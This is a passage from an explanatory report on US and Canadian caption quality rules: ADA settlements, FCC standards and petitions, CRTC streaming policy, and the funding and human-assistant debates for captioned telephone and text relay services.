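As automatic captions become cheap, fewer companies have a reason to offer none, so disputes should increasingly be about poor captions rather than missing ones. The cases partly fit this pattern. The Netflix suit was about missing captions, while the suits against Harvard and MIT were about both missing and inaccurate ones. In its 2022 complaint against Berkeley, the Department of Justice counted videos with only automatic captions alongside videos with none. The SiriusXM case began over missing transcripts, but much of the settlement is about improving transcript quality.

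A few prominent cases can't show how common this change is. Disability World's *The captioning lawsuit cluster* claims that at least 47 captioning disputes opened, settled or moved towards trial between January 2023 and April 2026, and that most of the argument has shifted from whether captions exist to whether they are accurate. However, it gives no docket numbers, so readers can't easily check the count, and it dates the Netflix consent decree to 2012 in one place and 2015 in another. The trend is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

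In 2025, a federal court in Washington considered whether existing captions were enough for one group of deaf people. The White House had stopped providing American Sign Language interpreters at its press briefings, and the NAD sued. The government argued that deaf people could use captions and transcripts. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the case as one about excluding deaf Americans from the White House's direct engagement with the public. The judge ordered the White House to provide interpreters while the case continued. Tan and Ligon (2025) report in *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump* that he clarified on 17 November that the White House had to take all reasonable steps to provide a simultaneous public feed with a visible interpreter.

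This ruling supports the general claim that text on a screen does not always provide access. But the problem was the language of the captions, not their accuracy. Some deaf people who sign have limited English, so even perfect English captions would not help them much. The ruling is therefore of little use in deciding what errors a provider may leave in captions for someone who reads English well.

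### Why the settlements do not set a standard

A judge who approves a consent decree checks that the agreement is fair and lawful, but doesn't have to decide what the ADA requires. SiriusXM and Pandora denied wrongdoing, and their settlement doesn't bind other podcast companies. Nick Kiego, the NAD's chief executive, said he hoped it would "serve as a benchmark" for other podcast providers. They may well copy it, especially if they expect the NAD to sue them next.

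The terms of a settlement also reflect what each side could afford and how likely it thought it was to win. The NAD may have agreed to 30 human-edited shows because it considered 30 enough, or because it preferred a guaranteed result to several more years in court. A later judge can't tell which from the number, so the settlement doesn't show that human editing of 30 shows is what equal access requires of a podcast company.

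Of the $1.5 million in the SiriusXM settlement, the four remaining individual plaintiffs receive $5,000 each and the NAD receives $15,000. The other $1.465 million covers legal fees, costs, expenses and monitoring. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under the part of the ADA that covers businesses, although state and city laws may allow them. A deaf person who has trouble with one company's captions therefore has little financial reason to sue alone. Cases that reach court tend to need an organisation such as the NAD, which has good reason to sue large companies and universities whose settlements will reach many people.

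A small business with equally bad captions may never be sued. If it were, and one word in 20 of its transcripts was wrong, the judge could not tell from the rulings in these cases whether that was too many.

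## The case for defined quality standards: broadcast and streaming rules

A regulator could decide in advance how many errors are too many, so that judges and deaf customers don't have to work it out afterwards. If the limit were one wrong word in 100, a company whose transcripts get one word in 20 wrong would know it was breaking the rules. Supporters of defined quality standards also want the regulator to check compliance, because an unchecked limit is little more useful than a vague duty. Most of them accept automatic captions in principle but want software and human captioners to pass the same test.

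Television has had caption quality rules for longer than video calls or podcasts. Even for television, regulators have been much more willing to describe good captions than to set numerical standards for them.

### What the FCC requires of television captions

In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecommunications, to make television accessible through captions. The FCC's 1997 rules required captions on all new, non-exempt English and Spanish programmes, but did not limit how many words could be wrong. Advocacy groups petitioned for quality rules in 2004. According to the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014), hundreds of people told the agency that captions were still garbled, incomplete or far behind the speech. The FCC agreed with the groups that the market had not given every provider enough reason to make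 good captions, and it adopted quality standards in February 2014.

The general test is whether captions convey a programme's sound to deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers to the same extent as the audio conveys it to hearing viewers. Advocates of equal access would like to apply the same test to podcasts and lectures. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, divides it into four requirements:

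- **Accuracy:** Captions must match the spoken words, in order, with correct spelling, punctuation and numbers. They must also identify speakers and describe music, sound effects and audience reactions "to the greatest extent possible, given the nature of the program".
- **Synchronicity:** Captions must appear when the speech starts and end at about the time it ends, as far as the type of programme allows. Viewers must have time to read them.
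- **Completeness:** Captions must run from the beginning of the programme to the end, "to the fullest extent possible".
- **Placement:** Captions must not cover faces, on-screen text or other important parts of the picture, overlap each other or run off the screen.

These requirements cover several failures that a count of wrong words would miss. Software that transcribed every word of a panel discussion correctly but never showed who was speaking would not meet the FCC's definition of accuracy.

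The rule also excuses "de minimis" errors, meaning ones too small to matter. To judge this, the FCC considers what went wrong and why, whether it kept happening, whether viewers could still understand the programme, and how quickly the company fixed the problem. For pre-recorded programmes, the rule excuses only these errors, because the producer had time to check the captions before broadcast.

The FCC is more lenient with live programmes and those recorded less than 24 hours before they first air. It accepts that some delay is inevitable and that fully accurate live captions may be impossible. When someone complains, it considers how understandable the programme was overall and how much the caption errors kept viewers from following it.

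Captions that got one word in 20 wrong would almost certainly break the rule in a pre-recorded drama. In a live news bulletin, the FCC would have to judge whether viewers could follow the bulletin, and reasonable officials might disagree.

The leniency also creates a problem with rare but serious errors. If a newsreader tells residents not to drink the tap water and the caption drops the word "not", viewers could still follow the rest of the bulletin, so the captions might pass a test of overall understandability. The FCC could still treat the error as serious, since it also considers the type of failure. It would have less reason to if it used a simple accuracy percentage, because captions with one wrong word in a 7,000-word programme are still 99.99% accurate.

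### Where the 99% figure comes from

The FCC's rules mention 99% accuracy as an example, not a requirement, in a list of voluntary best practices for companies that caption live programmes. Companies that follow the practices measure their accuracy, set their own minimum standard and audit samples of their work. To show how to calculate accuracy, the FCC uses a programme with 7,000 words and 70 errors, which gives 99%. A company could set a lower minimum and still follow the practices.

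Even at 99% accuracy, captions contain an error every 40 seconds on average if people on the programme speak at 150 words a minute.

In its full order, the FCC (2014) gave two main reasons for rejecting a numerical standard. One was the burden on industry. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, had argued that operators would need staff and equipment to monitor captions on nearly two million channels. The other was that a numerical standard might help viewers less than a description of good captions, because some errors are trivial and others make a programme hard to understand. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents many live captioners, told the FCC that there was no agreement on what the metrics should be. The FCC said it would reconsider numerical standards if its approach proved ineffective.

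The second reason is stronger, but the burden depends on how much monitoring a regulator demands. A regulator can find out whether a broadcaster's captions are usually good without checking every channel around the clock. Captions for ten minutes of speech, or about 1,500 words, should contain around 15 errors at 99% accuracy and 75 at 95%. A few short samples a month would be enough to tell apart broadcasters at those two levels, though they would probably miss an isolated serious error such as the lost "not".

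Good captions also cost little compared with most television. According to FCC figures, live captioning costs about $125 an hour and captioning in advance costs $375 to $500, while an hour-long drama could cost as much as $3 million. A duty that hardly affects a television network's budget may still be difficult for a weekly podcast or a town council.

The best practices have a different weakness. A programme supplier can certify either that its captions meet the four requirements or that it follows the best practices. Consumer groups objected that a company could follow every recommended step and still produce unusable captions. They wanted the FCC to judge only "the ultimate quality of captions delivered to consumers". The FCC replied that it expected the practices to lead to good captions, and promised to assess them after a year.

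The steps also assume that people produce the captions. Live captioners should have several telephone lines, maintain their dictionaries and keep up with current events. Captioning companies should screen, train and supervise them. These are sensible precautions against lost connections and unfamiliar names, but it is much less clear how a station that uses speech recognition software should follow them. In July 2026, the eCFR's text of the quality standards and best practices still did not mention speech recognition.

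The FCC already restricts one cheap captioning method, the "electronic newsroom technique", by name. The technique turns a newsreader's teleprompter script into captions, so it misses interviews, field reports and anything else unscripted. The FCC does not let the four largest broadcast networks, their affiliates in the 25 biggest markets or the most widely available cable networks rely on it for live programmes. In 2014 it let smaller stations keep using the technique because it feared they would otherwise cut local news, but it required them to script more of their weather, sport and other studio segments.

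That compromise, like the flexible approach to council meetings, makes allowances for bodies that might otherwise offer less. But the FCC set conditions to address the method's known weakness. A similar rule for speech recognition might require a station to load local place names into the software, or to have a person watch the captions during an emergency.

### The 2019 petition for caption metrics

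On 31 July 2019, a group of consumer organisations and research centres petitioned the FCC to go further. They included the NAD, the Hearing Loss Association of America and Telecommunications for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing, Inc. (TDI). In its statement on the petition, TDI said viewers routinely reported serious problems with captions on live news, sport and weather. TDI acknowledged that speech recognition could make captions faster and cheaper, but said the technology also routinely caused significant errors.

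The National Association of the Deaf's *We Demand Live Captioning Improvement* gives an example from Wimbledon, where a sprinkler went off during a mixed-doubles match and sprayed the players. The caption was so confusing that the NAD had to supply the commentator's words. Not much depended on that caption, but viewers rely on the same kind of live captioning for storm warnings.

The law firm Wiley's *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning Quality* (2019) lists the petitioners' three requests. They wanted the FCC to investigate the state of live captioning, then write rules with metrics that would apply to any captioning technology. In the meantime, they wanted a quick ruling on how the existing standards and best practices applied to speech recognition.

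Such a metric would let the FCC compare a human captioner who types a few seconds late with software that is faster but gets more names wrong. The agency would also not have to write new best practices for every technology. But if it set the threshold at the level of the best human captioners, it might drive out software that small stations could afford. With a threshold at the level of average software, stations that now pay for good human captions could switch to something worse and still comply.

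The court reporters' association supported the request on speech recognition. It also said that captioning was improving, largely because of the best practices (The JCR, *NCRA files comment with FCC about captioning quality*, 2019). Its members compete with speech recognition software, so they had a commercial interest in closer scrutiny of it.

### The broadcasters' objections

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) opposed the petition in its *Reply Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (October 2019). It drew on comments from NCTA and individual companies to argue that the existing system worked and that metrics would be costly and arbitrary.

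As evidence that the system worked, the NAB cited a 42% fall in caption complaints to the FCC after the 2014 order. It also pointed out that the FCC had issued no caption-related Notices of Apparent Liability, which formally propose fines, since the standards took effect.

Fewer complaints could mean that captions had improved, that people had given up complaining, or that they had moved from television to streaming services. The absence of proposed fines is even harder to interpret, since it could mean either that broadcasters were complying or that the FCC was not pursuing them. The groups' evidence also had weaknesses. They relied partly on an informal survey by the Hearing Loss Association of America, and the NAB fairly objected that nobody had published its response rate or explained how the survey was done. People who are angry about captions are more likely to fill in a survey about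 them. Neither side had measurements of caption quality from a random sample of programmes before and after 2014, which would have settled the question.

The NAB also argued that live captioners are human and will make mistakes whatever the rules are. This would be a good objection to requiring perfect captions, but a metric normally allows for some errors, and a broadcaster might prefer a known limit to the FCC's case-by-case judgement.

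The NAB's objection about how to count errors is more serious. Someone has to decide whether a wrong phrase is one error or four, and whether to count a misspelling that nobody would misunderstand. The petitioners themselves conceded that creating metrics had not become much simpler since 1997. Researchers were working on new metrics, but the NAB doubted that they would produce any that the industry and viewers could agree on. It warned that broadcasters might drop some live programmes rather than risk breaking an uncertain rule.

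But under the FCC's own best practices, captioning companies are already supposed to measure accuracy and set a minimum. To follow them, companies also have to decide how to count errors. The petitioners were in effect asking that everyone count the same way and that the result have consequences.

The NAB urged the FCC to be cautious about regulating speech recognition. Some of NCTA's members had found that software could produce more complete live captions than people did. The NAB expected software to improve faster and feared that special certifications would slow this down. It suggested that the FCC leave any discussion of best practices for the software to the agency's Disability Advisory Committee.

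The consumer groups answered these points at a meeting with FCC staff in January 2020. According to TDI, they agreed that speech recognition would help improve live captions, but they were concerned that stations were adopting it with no public guidance from the FCC, even though its accuracy varied widely between vendors. They asked the agency to make clear that stations must keep meeting the quality standards when they switch to software. The FCC could have confirmed this without choosing a metric or burdening stations that already complied, because the four requirements apply to captions however a station makes them.

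### Where the petition stands

The FCC does not appear to have granted or rejected the petition by early December 2026, more than seven years after the groups filed it. The Disability Advisory Committee later gave the agency guidance on AI for live captioning, as the NAB had suggested, according to *Updates to Telecommunications Relay Services Accessibility Frameworks Promise Significant Changes to FCC*. Its advice does not bind broadcasters. A new advisory committee covering consumer protection and accessibility first met in September 2025. Its priorities included robocalls as well as accessible communications.

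Next TV's *Advocates, Industry Spar at FCC Over Strict Caption Mandates* reports that advocacy organisations asked for live captioning metrics as part of a wider set of accessibility demands, while the NAB maintained that stations had successfully implemented the existing rules.

In August 2026 the FCC changed its caption rules, but only to reduce paperwork. The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026) excuses many suppliers of community and cable programmes from filing certifications if the channel or network files one for them. The duty to meet the four quality requirements stays the same. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, said that the change would not harm caption quality. The change is unlikely to make much difference in the short term, because the FCC adopted the filing requirement in 2016 but has still not finished the website on which suppliers are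 meant to file.

### Captions on video calls

The FCC also regulates video-conferencing services, so its rules will apply to the software used for many remote medical appointments. Services had to meet general accessibility rules by 3 September 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Those rules did not specify what a service had to do about captions.

In 2023 the FCC proposed more specific rules. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Updates Rules to Ensure That Video Conferencing Is Accessible to All* (2023), they would have required captions to be at least comparable in accuracy and delay to those on captioned telephone services. These publicly funded US services show callers with hearing loss the other person's words as text.

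Comparing video-call captions with telephone captions would not have given video-call companies a definite number to meet, though the comparison was attractive because both kinds of caption have to keep up with a live conversation. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* recommends starting a formal process to write standards for telephone captions and refining the measures of their quality. The group expected this work to lead eventually to thresholds for acceptable quality.

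The final rules in the FCC's *Access to Video Conferencing* (2024) require video conferencing services to offer at least one mode with captions. The captions should appear "accurately" and "synchronously", according to Cooley's *FCC to Require Video Conferencing Providers, Equipment and Software to Include Accessibility* (2024). Users must also be able to adjust how captions look. The rules took effect on 13 January 2025, and the FCC gave companies until 12 January 2027 to comply with the caption requirements.

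The deaf patient whose caption dropped the word "not" will be better protected than she is by the clinic's duty of effective communication alone. The company that makes the software will owe her accurate captions too, and it can fix a recurring fault for every clinic at once. In Compliance Magazine reports that the rules will also require services to let users bring in captions from a third party. A clinic could therefore hire a live captioner for a difficult appointment and show the text in the same call.

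Inaccurate captions will be harder to prove on a private call than on television. Anyone can record a news bulletin and compare the captions with the sound. A medical appointment usually leaves no recording, for good privacy reasons, and a patient who could not hear the doctor cannot say for certain what the captions left out. Companies could test their captions on staged appointments, much as Hughes and colleagues did, and publish the results. That would show how well the software usually performs, but not what happened on a particular patient's call.

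### Canada's rules for streaming and television

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), has been more willing to use numerical standards. Its *Regulatory policy for closed captioning provided by online streaming undertakings* (2026), published on 25 May, covers streaming services large enough to have to register with the CRTC, generally those with at least $10 million a year in Canadian broadcasting revenue. The policy does not cover videos people post on social media.

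The policy separates how much a service must caption from how good the captions must be. Within a year, services must caption all their new original programmes, live and pre-recorded. They must caption 80% of their catalogue within four years and all of it within five. The CRTC published proposed orders that would make these duties binding, most of them from 25 May 2027, and invited comments until the summer.

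The accuracy requirements are narrower, and they differ from those for Canadian television:

| Type of programme | Television | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-recorded | 100% | 100% for new originals |
| Live, in English | 98 points on the Canadian NER scale | No set rate |
| Live, in French | 85% | No set rate |

An NER score gives more weight to errors that human raters judge more damaging to the meaning. The CRTC states the French requirement as a plain accuracy rate, so the gap between 98 and 85 doesn't necessarily mean that it accepts much worse captions in French.

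For new original pre-recorded programmes on streaming services, 100% accuracy means that captions match the dialogue, have correct spelling, describe sounds and music, and identify the speakers and how they are speaking. The CRTC reasoned that a producer who takes care to remove faults from the soundtrack can take the same care with the captions. Some broadcasters already claimed to do this. HBO, for example, told the FCC before the 2014 order that its captions had fewer errors than its audio.

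The Canadian standard is closer to the American one than its numerical target would imply. The FCC excuses only minor errors in pre-recorded television programmes. A single typing mistake would technically miss the CRTC's target, but in practice the CRTC will have to decide which mistakes are worth pursuing, so it too will have to judge minor errors. A more important difference is which programmes the rules cover. The FCC requires captions on internet video to be at least as good as they were on television, but only for programmes that have been shown on US television with captions. Canada's policy also covers series that streaming companies make for their own platforms.

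The CRTC did not set an accuracy rate for live streaming because there was no agreement on what it should be or how to measure it. One accessibility group wanted a target of 100%, while others favoured matching the television standards. One objection was that no other country uses the Canadian version of NER, which would be awkward for a service that streams the same match to several countries. The CRTC also needed more than one attempt to settle the television standard. It set accuracy standards for live English captions in 2016, then reopened the question (CRTC, 2019) and finalised the current score in August 2019.

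The CRTC also set no accuracy rate for captions on programmes that streaming services get from other companies. Services argued that they had little control over these captions and would offer fewer titles if they had to guarantee perfection. The CRTC accepted that they generally lacked control, but said it would return to the issue.

### Why Canada is phasing in its captions

The CRTC gave services five years to caption their whole catalogues, partly because it was concerned that a shorter deadline would overwhelm human captioners and lead services to rely heavily on AI. Deaf people and accessibility groups had told it that automatic captions were worse when nobody checked them. The five years leave time to train more captioners and renegotiate contracts with suppliers. The CRTC also expects AI to improve enough to make captioning large catalogues more practical, but it avoided telling services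 which technology to use.

This is a reasonable compromise, but the 100% accuracy requirement does not apply to older programmes or to those from other companies. For films that have never had captions, the policy sets a deadline but no minimum accuracy, so a service could meet its five-year target by running thousands of old films through speech recognition and publishing the uncorrected text. The CRTC encourages services to do better, and captions carried over from television may already be good.

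The strictest accuracy duty applies to new original series, which well-funded producers mostly caption carefully already. Services are more likely to use unedited AI captions on live streams and back catalogues, for which the CRTC has set no accuracy rate. A supporter of defined standards could accept a lower accuracy rate for these programmes, as Canadian television does for live ones, because even a modest minimum would rule out captions that nobody can follow.

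Between 2013 and 2015, the British regulator Ofcom chose samples of live programmes, had broadcasters score the subtitles with the NER method and published the results. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) adopted a captioning standard in 2013 based on whether captions are readable, accurate and comprehensible, without requiring a score. The Australian test is closer to the FCC's, but Ofcom's exercise produced the kind of evidence missing from the American dispute.

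### What regulators can enforce

The FCC decided in 2014 to rely on complaints instead of audits. It said that year that companies generally fixed the problems behind informal complaints. A viewer has 60 days to complain and must give the channel, programme, date and time, and describe the problem in detail. The channel's distributor must then investigate, check the recorded programme stream and normally reply within 30 days.

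Complaints work best for obvious faults, such as captions that disappear after every commercial break. A deaf viewer can see that the captions have gone and report the time. She can't report a wrong dosage on a health programme if the caption looks normal. Hearing viewers could catch the mistake, but they have less reason to complain to the FCC.

If the FCC sees a pattern of poor captions, it can ask a company to explain what it has done about them. If the pattern continues, the company must submit a plan, carry out spot checks and report the results 180 days later. The FCC normally fines a company only after these steps, but it can skip them when the problem is systemic or deliberate. Viewers can't sue, because the rule gives the FCC sole authority over complaints under it. The NAD could sue SiriusXM under the ADA, but it can't sue a television station for breaking the FCC's caption standards.

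The FCC may have achieved a good deal through informal complaints. But it had not proposed any fines by October 2019, so a broadcaster deciding how much to spend on captions would have had little reason to fear a penalty.

Canada takes a more active approach, requiring television broadcasters to have certified evaluators score their live English captions every month, even if nobody complains. A station whose score falls from 98 to 96 will find out before its viewers have to petition for better captions. This requires trained people and regular work, which American broadcasters wanted to avoid.

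For streaming, the CRTC will rely more on reports. From November 2027 at the latest, each service will have to report its own quality standards for live captions, what it does about captions from other suppliers, and how many caption complaints it received. The CRTC will publish the complaint numbers. It can easily penalise a service for filing no report, but it would have trouble acting against bad live captions that meet the service's own low standards. Under the policy, services that repeatedly break the rules may face extra requirements, including more monitoring.

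Complaint numbers could also mislead. The CRTC encourages services to add a button for reporting caption errors. A service that adds one may report thousands of problems, while a competitor with worse captions and a hidden complaints form reports a dozen. To make the numbers comparable, the CRTC would need to know how many people used captions on each service and how easily they could complain. It could also check a random sample of programmes itself, which would give deaf viewers a fairer comparison without relying on them to find the mistakes.

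## The case for a right to a human captioner

A regulator can use monthly scores and random samples to check whether a company's captions are usually good, but these checks don't help a deaf woman whose captions stop making sense while she is on a call with a pharmacist who is explaining her prescription. Supporters of a right to a human captioner think she should be able to bring in a trained person during that call, however well the software performs for everyone else.

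Supporters of this right argue that average quality is the wrong target because caption errors cluster. Suppose a woman makes 100 calls. The software gets 98% of the words right on 95 of them but only 60% on the other five, all to her brother, whose accent it handles badly. Her average is about 96%. The company could raise that to 97% by improving only the 95 good calls, and she would still be unable to follow her brother.

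### Who pays for captioned telephone calls

Advocates have pressed this argument hardest over captioned telephone service (IP CTS), which lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the phone listen to the other party and read captions at the same time. Neither party to a call pays for the captions. Telephone and internet-calling companies contribute a share of their revenue to a national fund, which pays caption providers by the minute. The FCC's *Order* (2026) set the contribution for internet-based relay services at about 2.3% of the companies' revenue from customers. The fund needs $1.56 billion for the year to June 2027, an amount that also covers other services such as sign language relay. Captioned telephone service accounted for about $787 million of the previous year's budget, according to the FCC's *Order* (2025).

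In 1990, the ADA created the legal duty behind the fund. It requires relay services that let people with hearing or speech disabilities communicate "in a manner that is functionally equivalent" to the way other people use the telephone. It also requires the FCC to make these services available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", and not to discourage better technology.

Both sides can therefore find support in the statute. Advocates say that a call with unreadable captions isn't functionally equivalent to an ordinary call, even if most other calls go well. Companies that rely on software can answer that it provides the service more efficiently. Hearing people can usually deal with a bad call by asking the other person to repeat something or by ringing back on a better line, but ringing back won't help a caption user whose software can't handle the speaker's accent.

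### How the FCC came to fund automatic captions

Before 2020, every captioned call involved a communications assistant. The assistant usually repeated the other party's words into speech recognition software, as the Federal Register's *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) explains. In 2018 the FCC ruled that providers could use software alone.

The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), whose members included deaf, disability and veterans' organisations, asked the FCC to run more tests and set quality standards before paying anyone for fully automatic captions. It argued that the studies behind the 2018 decision didn't resemble real calls. It also warned that older customers who got bad captions were "more likely to suffer in silence than to switch providers".

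The FCC began certifying automatic-only providers in 2020. It proposed quality metrics the same year but was still developing them in January 2026, with a MITRE working group's recommendations to draw on. According to the FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and Order on Reconsideration* (2022), every provider was allowed to use software alone by the end of 2022. Automatic captions made up about 23% of monthly minutes in 2021. Their share has probably grown since, because more automatic-only companies have entered the market.

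For several years the FCC paid providers the same rate regardless of how they made their captions. In 2021 an automatic minute cost providers about $0.70 on average and a human-assisted minute about $1.00, including a 10% margin. From July the FCC paid $1.30 a minute, so providers kept about 60 cents beyond that on each automatic minute and 30 cents on each human-assisted one, which gave them a good reason to use software even on calls it handled badly.

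In 2024 the FCC set separate rates, partly to keep human assistance available. It lowers the automatic rate in steps and raises the human rate with an index of labour costs:

| Year from July | Software only, per minute | With an assistant | With an assistant paid above a set wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $1.56 |
| 2025–26 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $1.62 |
| 2026–27 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $1.68 |

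The wage needed for the highest rate is now $18.38 an hour. The gap between the two basic rates has grown from 18 cents to 50 cents a minute, so replacing assistants with software is less profitable than it was under a single rate. The rates make it easier to offer a human captioner, but a provider can still choose not to, which leaves its customers without one when the software fails.

### The 2024 petition to let callers switch

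In May 2024 the technology law clinic at the University of Colorado (TLPC) petitioned the FCC on behalf of TDI, the NAD and the Hearing Loss Association of America. The groups asked for a rule letting every caller choose a human assistant at the start of a call or switch to one partway through. They also asked the FCC to finish its work on metrics and to certify no more automatic-only providers until it had written the rule. TLPC said automatic captioning software did worst with non-standard accents and speech patterns, and that people who speak this way are also more likely to live and work in noisy places.

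The FCC asked for public comments that August. Three large providers, CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and Ultratec (with its affiliate CapTel), supported letting callers switch. Two others raised objections, which TLPC's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024) summarises and answers.

ClearCaptions reported that 89% of the automatic calls it evaluated in June 2021 had an accuracy of 95%. Nagish, an automatic-only provider, reported an average of 95% in laboratory tests. The clinic compared relying on such figures to sailing in a sea with an average depth of a mile, where a ship can still run aground. ClearCaptions' figure is a share of calls rather than an average, and it supports the clinic's case. If it means that 89% of calls reached at least 95% accuracy, the other 11% fell short, and someone who made two calls a day would have about three such calls every two weeks. Software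 has improved since 2021, so the number of these calls is probably lower now, but the petitioners' argument holds as long as some calls keep failing.

Both companies argued that callers could already choose between automatic-only providers and providers with assistants. But a caller can't change provider during a call, and some people can't choose one at all. In prisons and emergency shelters, the institution may register the device and pick the provider. In January 2024, the FCC gave one company, Global Caption, a two-year conditional certification to caption calls in prisons and jails, and later extended it to June 2026.

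ClearCaptions also worried that a choice of captioning methods would confuse some customers, especially older ones, and that they might switch to an assistant when the software was doing better. Its own system makes the switch automatically, moving a call to an assistant when it predicts that the software will caption poorly. The clinic called it offensive to suggest that callers couldn't judge when they needed help. It said they were in the best position to notice a failure because they were the ones trying to read the captions.

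That is true of captions that make no sense, but a caller may not notice a dropped "not". People who use captioned telephones often have some hearing, which can help them catch such errors, but they will still miss many. ClearCaptions' system could help if it detects a noisy line even when the text looks normal. It can also be wrong, and then the caller needs a way to overrule it. A provider could offer both automatic transfers and a button for the caller, so the company's system is not a good reason to refuse the button.

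Nagish objected that automatic-only companies would have to open call centres and train staff. The clinic took no view on how these companies should provide assistants, but it expected new business models to emerge and noted that CaptionCall was willing to look into selling the service wholesale. CaptionCall, which supports switching, has a commercial interest in a rule that would force its competitors to become its customers. Still, its willingness suggests that a small company might not need its own call centre.

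The clinic also argued that letting callers switch to a human assistant would help improve the software. Changing providers takes time, so a company can neglect its captions without losing many customers. If callers could ask for an assistant, each request would show the company where its software might be failing. The FCC could use records of these requests to compare providers. The records would miss errors that callers didn't notice, but they would come from real calls, unlike laboratory tests.

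The FCC does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December 2026. ClearCaptions argued that the petition was really a late challenge to the 2018 decision and that the FCC should start with a general inquiry. The clinic replied that the agency already had six more years of evidence and could go straight to proposing a rule.

### Automatic text relay and the FCC's 2026 proposal

The same dispute has since reached text relay, also called IP Relay, in which a deaf or speech-disabled person types and the other party talks. Traditionally, a communications assistant (CA) reads the typed words aloud and types the reply. In late 2024 the FCC conditionally certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to do both jobs with software. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted in January, the FCC asked how it should regulate this existing automatic service and whether it should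 "ensure that CA-assisted IP Relay does not disappear entirely".

One option is to require a human in every text relay service. The FCC mentioned the 2024 petition only in a footnote, as a similar request about captioned telephones. The other option is to let customers choose between automatic and human services, but they would lose that choice if T-Mobile left the market, because it was the only company still offering human-assisted text relay.

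The FCC also asked whether text relay should meet a stricter accuracy standard than captioned telephone service. The FCC believes that most captioned telephone users combine the captions with what they can hear, while most text relay users have only the text. This applies the distinction between convenience users and dependent users to services where nearly every user has a disability.

The FCC also asked how to test the software, including whether an independent body should do it or companies could test themselves, and whether to publish the results on a dashboard. It asked how to test for people who read the text on a braille display, and whether a company that failed should have to submit a plan for improvement or lose some of its payment until it met the standard. For now, the only standard for the spoken half of the service is that assistants must speak clearly, which is hard to apply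 to a synthetic voice.

Text relay still has the payment problem that the FCC addressed for captioned telephones in 2024. The fund pays the same $2.27 a minute whether a person or a computer handles the call, more than twice the $0.95 it pays for automatic telephone captions. The FCC was mainly concerned that companies offering both services would bill captioned calls as text relay. But a single rate also rewards companies for using computers instead of people, which makes it harder for human-assisted text relay to continue. In June 2026 the FCC extended the rate for another year and postponed a decision on separate rates.

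The notice also includes a proposal to use software alongside a human. In video relay, a deaf person signs and an interpreter speaks for her, but she can't hear the interpreter. The FCC asked whether providers should have to caption the interpreter's words so that she can check them. For example, a patient who signed that she was allergic to penicillin could see whether the interpreter had named the right drug to the nurse.

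Comments closed on 18 May 2026, under the timetable in the FCC's *CGB Announces Comment Dates for Internet-Based TRS Modernization NPRM* (2026). The FCC appears not to have issued a final rule on automatic text relay by early December. Its *Report and Order* (2026) changed the relay rules in August only by dropping a requirement about an old text format.

### When a public body must provide a human captioner

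Outside telephone services, the closest thing to a right to a human captioner comes from a Department of Justice regulation, 28 CFR 35.160, which requires state and local governments to give primary consideration to a disabled person's request. The department interprets this to mean that a government must provide the aid the person requests unless it can show that another aid would be equally effective for that person, or that the requested aid would be an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service.

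Suppose a deaf man is appealing a demolition order, and the city holds the hearing on a video call with automatic captions. He asks for a trained human captioner (CART) instead. The city can't refuse just because the captions are already on. It has to show that they will let him follow and answer the witnesses as well as a hearing person could. The software's average accuracy wouldn't prove this if three engineers were likely to discuss load-bearing walls and talk over each other. If the city can't show that the captions would work, it must provide CART or show that doing so would be an undue burden or fundamentally alter the hearing.

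The city might well be able to show that automatic captions are enough for a ten-minute call about bin collection. The rule gives the man's request great weight, but it doesn't entitle him to a human captioner whenever he asks for one.

A federal appeals court applied the rule to CART in 2013, in *K.M. v. Tustin Unified School District*. Two California high school students with hearing loss had asked for CART in class, and their school districts refused. The districts argued that they had met their duties under special education law, which requires a suitable education for each disabled child. The court held that meeting those duties didn't necessarily satisfy the ADA's requirements of effective communication and primary consideration. It sent the cases back without deciding whether the students should get CART. The case didn't involve automatic captions, but a school that offers them instead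 of CART would face the same test.

Primary consideration doesn't apply to employers. An employer must make reasonable accommodations for a deaf applicant, but it can choose among those that would be effective. If it chooses automatic captions, an applicant who challenges that choice has to show that they were ineffective, and it isn't enough that she asked for something better.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, whose video-interview platform Intuit used. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman, identified as D.K., who worked for Intuit and wanted a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for an automated video interview and Intuit refused. She didn't get the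 promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening".

Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment for this interview. HireVue's answer is relevant to the complaint's other main allegation, that automated scoring put a deaf Indigenous speaker at a disadvantage, but it doesn't settle whether D.K. could follow the interview without a human captioner. Federal law requires the commission to keep such complaints confidential while it handles them, so the public may learn the outcome only if one side announces it or the case goes to court.

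### Cost, shortage, privacy and delay

Giving callers a right to switch to a human assistant would cost much less than providing one on every call. The $787 million budgeted for captioned telephones in 2025–26 would have paid for at most 750 million automatic minutes. If callers had moved a tenth of those minutes to assistants paid at the highest rate, the fund would have spent about $43 million more, or 5% of that budget. That is a modest sum for a fund that collects from the whole industry, although it leaves out the cost of keeping assistants ready for calls that may not come, and more callers might switch.

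A town council has no such fund. In 2014 the FCC cited a rate of $125 an hour for live television captioning. At that rate, a two-hour hearing would cost $250, which most councils could afford occasionally. A public college with a deaf student in class for 15 hours a week would pay $1,875 a week. The undue burden defence takes account of this difference, but the student's access then depends partly on how rich her college is.

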